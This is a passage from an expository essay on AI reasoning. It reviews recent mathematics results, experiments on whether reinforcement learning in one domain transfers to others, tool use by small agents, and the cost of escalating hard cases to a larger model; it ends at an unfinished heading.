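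These models weakened the case that hard proofs need a formal specialist. Without Lean to reject wrong steps, a system that works in ordinary language has to rely on a language model's own judgment to recognize a failing argument. *MaxProof*, from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes one way to build that judgment. The company trained its M3 model to write, verify and refine proofs, and added an evolutionary search over candidate proofs. It reports scores above the human gold threshold on IMO 2025 and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The generator and the evaluator in this system are both learned, but people designed the loop around them.

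### Small models with a narrow strength

If hard mathematics requires general ability, a model too small to know much about the world should be bad at it. Researchers at the Chinese company Sina Weibo have tested this with very small language models. Their first, VibeThinker-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and started from a model trained mainly on mathematical text. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor twice that size.

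The table compares contest scores with scores on GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions that depend heavily on specialist knowledge. AIME 2025 is an American contest with short numerical answers, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems of olympiad difficulty. The figures for the smaller VibeThinker come from *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025). The rest come from Xu and colleagues, who took the other models' scores mainly from published reports and leaderboards.

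| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 74.4 | – | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 91.4 | 76.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 79.8 | 48.7 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 72.9 | 54.9 | 78.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 96.1 | 81.8 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 96.0 | 83.1 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B scores about seven points below Gemini 3 Pro on olympiad problems and about 22 points below it on science questions. The comparison with Qwen3.5-4B is probably more informative because the two models are nearly the same size. VibeThinker-3B scores 28 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B on olympiad problems and six points lower on science questions. A model can evidently get much better at contest mathematics without a matching gain in scientific knowledge.

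This is good evidence for Drexler's view of knowledge, but he and his critics disagree mainly about reasoning. Xu and colleagues explain their results by supposing that checkable reasoning compresses into a reusable core of skills such as search, constraint satisfaction and error correction, while each additional fact takes up more space. If they are right, a small model can have narrow knowledge and still have reasoning skills that would work on other subjects. They inferred that this core exists from test scores and didn't look for it inside the network.

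VibeThinker-3B is not a pure mathematics specialist either. Its developers started with a coding model and trained it on general conversation and on stronger models' worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. They then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and science, in that order. A final stage trained the model to follow instructions, and it scores about as well as much larger models on that skill. The science score rose by more than 23 points between the two VibeThinkers while the AIME score rose by 17, so the size of the gap depends partly on what the developers chose to train.

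The second stage of imitation kept only problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least three-quarters of eight attempts, and only solutions of 5,000 tokens or more. Reinforcement learning dropped problems that the model always or never solved, so here, too, the hardest problems contributed nothing directly. It gave the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time.

### More computation for each problem

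VibeThinker-3B can also use more computation on a problem. It writes 32 solutions, picks out five key claims from each and tries to refute them. Each solution is weighted by the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. The weight is 1 if all five survive, about 0.33 if one fails and about 0.08 if two fail. The model then selects the answer with the largest total weight.

On HMMT 2025, another American contest, this raised the score from 89.3 to 95.4, removing 57% of the errors. It removed 18% of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench and only 9% on GPQA-Diamond. Checking claims helps little when a necessary fact is missing, and it also helps less on problems so hard that few of the 32 solutions are right.

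Larger models show a similar pattern on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that the research organization Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), typical FrontierMath problems take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

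A better model helped much more than a second run. Before Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro, models had solved 13 of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems across all runs combined. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later record.

| Model | Problem set | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | original | about 5% |
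| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | corrected | 97.6% |

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports the last figure and adds that Astra, OpenAI's newest general model, later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Part of the final jump comes from corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. On the old set, a model could lose points for a correct answer.

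OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, which could have inflated its models' scores. The results show no sign of this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, and GPT-5.2 Pro also did better on the second group.

### A fixed budget on open problems

FrontierMath problems have known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) was designed to test AI on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, chose ones that seemed especially hard and interesting. If a person solved any of them, the solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

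Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and must produce a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. It can use up to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it has Lean, ordinary mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra make further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five conjectures in all.

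| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for Astra's benchmark run. The extra spending produced three more solutions, each to a conjecture that Astra solved only some of the time. Repeated attempts solved none of the other 56. If Astra had a 2% chance of success on each attempt, 172 failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. More test-time compute seems to help a great deal on problems near the limit of a model's ability, but very little on problems beyond that limit.

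That edge moved quickly. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by someone, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions don't belong on the same curve because they didn't follow the benchmark's protocol. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of problems in advance and reported results for all of them because announcements of AI successes usually leave out failures.

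The scores may also understate Astra's mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's library. Every model tested was general, so the results also can't show whether a specialist with the same training budget would have done worse.

### Research problems and contest problems

Someone has already solved every olympiad problem with methods a talented student could know, but nobody knows in advance whether an open problem can be solved, or with what methods. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a general AI system's solution of a prominent open problem "qualitatively different" from success on olympiad problems.

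For many of the problems that AI solved first, the difference was small. A problem can stay open for decades because few people have tried it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that Erdős problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO, and it classes problem 728 as open but minor and within reach of known methods. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled as open. The project led to 13 successes, some of which consisted of finding an existing solution in the literature.

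The later solutions are harder to dismiss. Bloom had criticized the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, but he considers AI's solutions to three famous ones a turning point. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI proof used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

Astra answered Erdős problem 1 with a tool from another field, linear algebra, even though the problem involves only whole numbers and addition. The problem asks how small the numbers in a set can be if every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Doubling gives a set of *n* numbers with a largest member of 2^(*n*−1). Erdős believed that no set could improve on this by more than some constant factor, however large *n* became. Astra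 disproved this by constructing a sequence of matrices, which are grids of numbers, and turning them into sets that improve on doubling by more than any constant factor.

Every mathematician who tried the problem knew linear algebra, so a lack of that knowledge didn't hold them back. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an experiment on a different set of open conjectures, in which giving models access to the store of papers made no difference to their accuracy. This suggests that the difficulty lies in recognizing which known mathematics applies. It doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant, because the models had probably absorbed much of the relevant mathematics in training.

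A small specialist might fail at this recognition. A model that has never learned a field can't recognize when the field is relevant, and searching a library is hard without some idea of what to look for. One could separate the two demands by giving a model like VibeThinker-3B a list of the results that a FrontierMath problem needs, without saying how to use them. If its score approached a large model's, the large model's advantage would be mostly knowledge.

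Problem 74 fits the idea of a knowledge barrier less well. It concerns networks of points that can almost be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some such networks might still need infinitely many colours, however close they came to needing only two. Astra proved that if they come close enough, three colours always suffice. The proof is elementary and works by removing a few lines at a time until two colours are enough, then putting the lines back in stages while controlling where the third colour appears. A contest student could follow the main idea, but finding it required a long chain of the right intermediate statements.

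Choosing those statements may be the most demanding part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. This is close to the fourth premise of the argument about hard instances, that hard cases break up into subproblems nobody could list in advance. AlphaProof used brute force, with hundreds of thousands of variants, and so remained a specialized system. Astra had to find its own intermediate steps on a budget of about $300, which leaves much less room for exhaustive search.

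In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. Users then got two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove at least one of the results in an ordinary chat window. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, takes this as a sign that the barrier is often just asking the right question. These users had an advantage, though, because they already knew that a language model could solve the problem.

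## Whether training on hard narrow problems improves reasoning elsewhere

Xu and colleagues explained the strength of their small mathematics models by hypothesizing that checkable reasoning compresses into a reusable core of skills, such as search and error correction. Similarly, if a model must learn general skills to solve the hard problems in one field, training in that field should also improve its performance in others. Several groups have tested this prediction since 2025.

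### How a transfer experiment works

To test whether training transfers between domains, researchers measure a language model's scores in several domains, train a copy by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on problems from one domain, and then repeat all the tests. If a copy trained on mathematics also gets better at logic puzzles, some of what it learned has transferred. Training other copies on other domains shows whether the choice of domain matters, since all the copies start with the same parameters.

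A model's score in an untrained domain can rise because it has learned where to write its answer, even if its reasoning has not improved. The checking program looks for the answer in a particular place, for instance between two markers, and a model that solves the problem but writes its answer somewhere else scores zero. Training on any domain that uses the same markers will correct this habit and raise the model's scores in the other domains that use them.

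### From one kind of puzzle to another

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) describe a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, in categories such as algebra, logic and games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Alibaba's three-billion-parameter model, on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Scores rose in all five categories they tried. Algebra went from 5.0% to 16.7% and arithmetic from 89.7% to 96.0%, while cognition gained only two points. Games went from zero to 3.3%, which they take as a sign that training can produce new abilities. But they ran the test three times on 50 problems, so 3.3% is about five correct answers out of 150.

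They also tested models on categories the models hadn't trained on. The table gives scores in percent, and a dash marks a combination they didn't report.

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
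| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Scores rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, sometimes by more than 20 points. These results seem to support the prediction strongly, though one of the largest gains is doubtful evidence for it. The model trained on games soon stopped improving at games, yet its algebra score rose by nearly 22 points. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carried over, but a model that learned little about games had little such skill to carry over. It may instead have learned something simpler, such as correct formatting. The training reward included a bonus for this, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early improvement in training to that bonus.

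The starting model also mattered. After training on the library's mathematical categories, the Qwen model's score on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. A similarly sized Llama model from Meta improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

The role of formatting is easier to see in *Can One Domain Help Others?* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), because they trained both the base version of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and the instruct version, which had already been trained to follow instructions. One test used zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out facts such as who lives in which house from a list of clues. The base version solved 0.3% of them at first, 21% after training on mathematics and 31% after training on programming. The instruct version solved 31.5% before any of this training, 30% after mathematics and 32% after programming. Training at most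 raised the base version to about the instruct version's starting score, so the base version probably learned mostly to answer in the way the test required.

Formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. Training on mathematics raised the instruct version's score on these puzzles from 10% to 25%, and training on programming raised it to 18%.

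### Mathematics, code and less familiar subjects

Li, Pan and colleagues also found that training on mathematics often hurt coding. Training on general mathematics problems lowered the average score on two coding tests from 67.5% to 60.6% for the base version and from 72.9% to 65.8% for the instruct version. The base version's scores on the two tests moved in opposite directions, rising from 70% to 82% on HumanEval and falling from 65% to 39% on MBPP. Both tests involve writing short programs, but MBPP includes three worked examples before each question and HumanEval includes none. It seems unlikely that the model became both much better and much worse at programming, so at least one of the changes probably comes from how it handled the prompt.

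Narrower training did more harm. Training only on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, cut the base version's HumanEval score from 70% to 24%, though the instruct version lost only three points.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on six domains separately, using 3,000 problems from each. The domains were mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and simulation, in which a model mainly predicts what a program will output. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly after training on problems from the same domain. The pattern was much the same for both sizes.

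Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), and that almost any practice in reasoning helps them use this knowledge. If training on hard problems built general reasoning ability instead, we would expect it to improve performance on logic puzzles too, since those need little specialist knowledge.

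Within mathematics and code, transfer also helped more on easy tests than on hard ones. Scores on basic programming exercises rose readily after training in other domains, but scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems, rose much less. On ARC-AGI and the hardest simulation test, the gains were marginal or negligible. This counts against the prediction more directly, because mechanisms a model developed for hard problems should help with hard problems elsewhere.

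A model trained on all six domains together usually did about as well in each domain as a model trained only on that domain's 3,000 problems, and sometimes better. The mixed model had more training data in total, but the other 15,000 problems didn't seem to reduce what it learned from each domain.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained models of the same two sizes on their full collection of about 92,000 problems from all six domains and compared them with published specialists. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, while their own model of that size scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and theirs scored 45.2%. But the puzzle test gave partial credit, so even random guesses should normally score above 0.5%. Open-Reasoner-Zero may have failed to produce a readable solution, so its score is weak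 evidence of how well it can reason through the clues.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of specialist models. It compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from, on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, law, medicine, finance and checking facts against tables. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the domains each model was trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. In an extreme case, a coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it.

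The developers of these models had used different methods and data, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained one on mathematics, one on programming, and one on other subjects that require broad knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. The model could already follow instructions and write out its reasoning, so it had less to gain from learning a format than a base model would. Training on mathematics or programming helped with the other, but neither transferred well to the legal, medical and financial tests.

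Hu and colleagues conclude that skills transfer between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. One of their results doesn't quite fit this explanation, because training on the knowledge-heavy subjects improved performance in mathematics and code but didn't reliably improve it in other knowledge-heavy subjects. This result is closer to that of Cheng, Hao and colleagues, who found that performance in mathematics and code improved after training on many different subjects.

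### Learning from attempts and learning by imitation

Developers can also train a model on mathematics by having it imitate worked solutions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning. They found that reinforcement learning carried over to more domains and better preserved the model's other abilities.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) reused their data on two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained one copy of each model by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy to imitate 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table shows some of the scores.

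| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Gemma, before | Gemma, reinforcement | Gemma, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
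| Science (science) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised Qwen's score on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics but Gemma's on only 4. On several tests, one model's score rose while the other's fell. A result from one model is therefore not enough to show that mathematics training improves planning or harms tool use.

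Imitation lowered Qwen's scores on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma's on all of them. Some of these drops may not be due to forgetting. Qwen scored zero on one science test, but its score on another rose from 42% to 56%. It can't have forgotten all its science, so its answers to the first test were probably too long or in an unusable form.

Reinforcement learning can also create habits that don't suit another task. In one test case, Qwen had to use a software tool to look up five facts about axolotls. The original model made one correct call to the tool. After training on mathematics, the model started with the same call, but then requested the tool's output, made up the rest of the exchange and repeated its calls, so its answer was wrong.

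### Choosing different strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues try to explain all these gains and losses with one mechanism. They assume that a model has a fixed set of strategies, and that it solves a problem by first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training changes how often it chooses each one. The change spreads more to new problems that the model represents internally in much the same way as the training problems.

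For a new problem, let *S* be the set of strategies that similar training problems favoured most, and *V* the set of strategies that would work. In the limiting case that they analyse, the trained model chooses a working strategy with probability

*P*(*S* and *V*) / *P*(*S*)

where *P* gives the original model's probabilities. For example, suppose the original model would try brute force 60% of the time, derive a formula 30% of the time and work backwards 10% of the time. If training favours the last two equally, brute force disappears and the others keep their three-to-one ratio, so the model derives a formula 75% of the time. On a problem that only a formula can solve, its chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30% to 75%. On one that only brute force can solve, it falls from 60% to zero.

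The theory also explains why imitation might do more harm. Reinforcement learning favours every strategy that gets the training problems right, whereas imitation favours only those that appear in the worked solutions. Those solutions came from another Qwen model, which may be why copying them harmed Gemma more.

To see whether strategies changed, Cheng, Huang and colleagues had a language model classify the methods that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after mathematics training. Qwen attempted each question 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a method that didn't appear in the original model's attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's programs compared every pair of positions. After training, 11 of the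 16 used binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search.

These methods may not have been new to the model. If the original model used a method 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance that none of 16 attempts used it. But the theory can't settle whether the methods were new, because it assumes that the set of strategies never changes. It shows only that a change in which existing strategies the model prefers would be enough to produce both transfer and forgetting.

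The same study measured how transfer grows with training. Over the first 200 training steps, Qwen's scores were close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the computation used:

score = starting score + *B* × log(*C* / *C*₀)

Here *C* is the computation used so far, and *B* and *C*₀ are fitted to the data. With mathematics training alone, the fitted values of *B* imply that doubling the computation added about 3.9 points on AIME 2024, 3.2 on the planning test and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues continued training to nearly twice the computation, the fitted curves still predicted the mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

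They also trained a version of Qwen on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. After 200 steps it reached 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% for the version trained only on mathematics. Some programming practice seems to have helped with mathematics more than the extra mathematics it replaced. The run with both subjects showed signs of levelling off when training continued. Cheng, Huang and colleagues justify such curves theoretically only over a limited range of computation, so the fits don't establish where either run would stop improving.

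### Games as the training domain

If general reasoning came from mathematics in particular, training on games should transfer less than training on mathematics. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, one on 100 difficult mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. Each copy then had three attempts at each of the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym.

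When the models could write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt, the original model got 56.0% right, the copy trained on programming 59.0%, the one trained on mathematics 62.3% and the one trained on games 63.5%. When they could write only 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the copy trained on mathematics did best. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each copy once, so the small difference between games and mathematics might not appear again if they repeated the training.

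The two copies' training also differed in variety, not just subject. The mathematics copy practised the same 100 problems repeatedly, while the games copy trained on varied situations within each of its 100 games. That variety could account for some of the games copy's success, as it did when small networks moved from memorizing sequences to computing from them.

Part of the improvement may also come from the model finishing more of its answers within the length limit. After training on games, it hit the limit in 7% of its attempts, down from 23%, and its average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Training on mathematics and programming also made the model hit the limit less often. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say these measurements don't identify the cause of the higher accuracy.

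Training on games didn't clearly improve performance on harder tasks. Accuracy on recent mathematics contests stayed at about 78%. The share of real software bugs the model fixed fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one set and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

### Drawing abilities out or creating them

All of these studies began with models pretrained on huge amounts of text, including proofs, programs and worked puzzles. Reinforcement learning may therefore only make the models use abilities they already had. If so, transfer from mathematics to planning would show that pretraining had produced general abilities, but it would be little evidence of what the hard mathematics problems had added.

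Cheng, Hao and colleagues review several findings that support this explanation. Models have improved at mathematics after training on a single example, or with rewards that were random or known to be wrong. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. These methods work especially well on Qwen models and much less well on some others, which is a problem because most of the transfer experiments used Qwen.

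One way to check whether training has added new abilities is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. Pass@*N* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. After mathematics training, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16% to 33% with one attempt but fell from 90% to 83% with 1,024. The trained model found correct answers more often, but it didn't solve any question that the original couldn't solve with enough attempts. On AIME 2025, however, the score with 1,024 attempts rose from 77% to 83%. Each change at 1,024 attempts comes from two questions.

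Results on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, are better evidence that training added something. After training on mathematics, Qwen could solve 51 of 100 BoxNet problems within 1,024 attempts, up from 34, and Gemma could solve 30, up from 16. On one problem, the original Gemma failed all 1,024 times, while the trained version succeeded 749 times. Formatting probably doesn't explain the difference, at least in the pair of answers that Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined, because both were in the required form.

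Even this doesn't prove that training created a new ability. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have up to about a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt. Cheng, Hao and colleagues add that Pass@*N* also depends on settings that control how much a model's attempts vary. A model can solve fewer problems over many attempts simply because its attempts have become more alike.

Testing a network trained from scratch on one domain would give clearer evidence, because any general reasoning ability it had would have to come from that training or from the network's design. The small puzzle solvers were trained this way, but they were tested only on the kinds of puzzles they had trained on, sometimes in a different size.

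Researchers couldn't test such a network directly on another domain, because it wouldn't have learned what the symbols there mean. They would have to measure how quickly it learned the second domain. For instance, they could train one network on hard Sudokus and another on easy ones, leave a third untrained, and then teach all three to find routes through mazes. If training on hard Sudokus teaches a search procedure that also works on mazes, the first network should need the fewest mazes to learn the task. A negative result would be less informative, because a small network might learn a general procedure but be unable to apply it to a new kind of input.

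### Whether harder problems transfer more

If only the hard problems in a narrow task require general reasoning, then training on them should improve reasoning in other domains more than training on the easy ones does. None of these studies isolates that difference.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues come closest to testing whether training on hard narrow problems improves reasoning elsewhere. They trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on a full collection of mathematics problems, and another copy on a subset that was harder on average.

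| Test | Trained on all problems (%) | Trained on harder problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Training on harder problems raised scores on all three mathematics tests but lowered three of the four scores in other domains. At face value, this is closer to Drexler's expectation that stronger optimization for a task makes a system more specialized. The exception was MultiHiertt, the harder of the two table tests, where the score rose by 3.5 points, and the score on the harder coding test hardly changed. These results are weak evidence that training on hard problems helps with hard problems in other domains, because only one score rose.

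The experiment also changed more than difficulty. To make the harder subset, Cheng, Hao and colleagues removed problems that a weak model almost always solved, problems that a strong model never solved, and problems whose official answers were probably wrong. The full collection still contained the hard problems. Accuracy on HumanEval collapsed after about 100 steps of training on the harder subset, possibly because training became unstable or the model picked up a habit unsuited to the test.

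They also measured difficulty by how often two models failed, which doesn't separate problems that need a long computation from those that need an unusual fact or are confusingly worded.

Reasoning Gym's generators would allow a better test, since they can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules or the knowledge it requires. Researchers could train one copy of a model on small graphs and another on large ones, then compare them on algebra and logic. Stojanovski and colleagues varied difficulty in one experiment, on spelling words backwards. One model started with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones as it improved. It learned faster than a model that got words of all lengths from the start and did better on the longest words, but they tested both models only on that task. Their result also suggests that a model that begins with large graphs might fail every attempt and learn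 nothing, so researchers would need to choose graphs that the model can sometimes solve, or let both copies practise on small graphs first.

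## Whether hard cases can be handled outside the narrow system

In all the transfer experiments, the models had to solve the hard problems themselves. A real service can instead call a program that searches, pass the case to a more capable system, or learn in advance from that system's solutions. The seventh premise of the argument about hard instances rules out all of these options. Someone could therefore accept the other six premises and still expect to build a narrow service that handles its hardest cases.

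### Tools that do the searching

Drexler argues that, under the right optimization pressures, a system trained with access to an efficient resource will not develop its own equivalent ability. For example, a scheduling service trained alongside a good constraint solver should learn to call the solver instead of learning to search. Developers could then test the solver separately and tell when the service was searching, because it would have to call the solver.

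Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, make a similar suggestion about search that developers build into a system. The learned part would supply only an objective, and a hand-written procedure would search for outputs that score well on it. The stronger that procedure is, the less searching the learned part needs to do. They say this might reduce the benefit of a mesa-optimizer, but they don't test it.

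It should be possible to handle hard Sudoku puzzles outside the narrow system. A service that solves puzzles from photographs needs a network to read the digits and a backtracking program to solve the puzzle. The service would solve even the hardest grids, although the network had never learned to guess what goes in an empty cell and nothing in its training would require it to.

But a tool removes the need for an ability only if training scores the network and the tool together. Training a network to match the tool's output teaches the network that ability. The chess engine Leela has a hand-written tree search, yet its network learned to look ahead. Its developers trained the network to predict the moves the search prefers, so a network that could anticipate the search got a better score. Similarly, extra training in Hex let networks play as well with less search.

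The argument also fails when the hard part is deciding what to ask the tool. A constraint solver can't turn a school's needs into constraints, and o3 had to work out for itself that a brute-force program would help check its answers. Lean can reject a bad proof step, but it doesn't suggest which lemma to prove. In each example the tool searches or checks, while the system directing it has to supply new goals and subproblems. According to the fourth premise, hard cases need this retargetable part.

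Some researchers had argued that small language models would be good enough for most work once they could leave computation and knowledge to external tools. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, tested how far tools make up for a weaker model. They collected 753 problems about finding information or coding, and had three experts time how long people take to solve them. They then ran four Qwen3 language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as tool-using agents. The table shows the smallest agent's success rate as a percentage of the largest agent's.

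| Time a person needs | Finding information | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | 87 | 92 |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes | 25 | 17 |

Access to tools did not close the gap between the small and larger agents on long tasks. The larger agents often used at least as many tokens as the small ones there, so their advantage did not come from finding shorter solutions.

This is only indirect evidence against Drexler. Alazraki and colleagues used the models without further training, whereas his argument concerns systems that train with the tool. Human solution time also does not distinguish problems that need long computation from those that depend on a hard-to-find fact. And the largest model was small by 2026 standards, so the experiment shows that directing tools takes ability, but not how general that ability has to be.

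### Passing hard cases to a slower system

A second arrangement is escalation. A cheap specialist handles most cases and passes the difficult ones to a slower, more general reasoner. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, that the specialist costs 1 unit per case and that the reasoner costs 1,000. The specialist solves every easy case and no hard ones. Let *h* be the share of cases that are hard, *m* the share of hard cases that the specialist fails to pass on, *f* the share of easy cases that it passes on by mistake and *R* the cost of the reasoner. Since the specialist sees every case first, the average cost is

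1 + *R* × [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*]

| Arrangement | Cost per case | Hard cases solved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 1 | 0% |
| Everything goes to the reasoner | 1,000 | 100% |
| Perfect escalation | 11 | 100% |
| 20% of hard cases missed, 5% false alarms | 58.5 | 80% |
| 10% of hard cases missed, 5% false alarms | 59.5 | 90% |
| 20% of hard cases missed, 1% false alarms | 18.9 | 80% |

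Perfect escalation costs about a ninetieth as much as sending every case to the reasoner. If escalation misses 20% of hard cases and wrongly sends on 5% of easy ones, the saving is still large, but the service costs more than five times as much as with perfect escalation. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from the false alarms. Easy cases are so common that, even at a 5% false-alarm rate, only about 14% of the cases that reach the reasoner are hard.

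Missed cases are easy to overlook because they add nothing to the bill and barely lower the average score. The service gets 99.8% of all cases right but fails on a fifth of the hard ones, and in each of those failures the specialist returns a wrong answer without warning.

### How a specialist could tell that a case is hard

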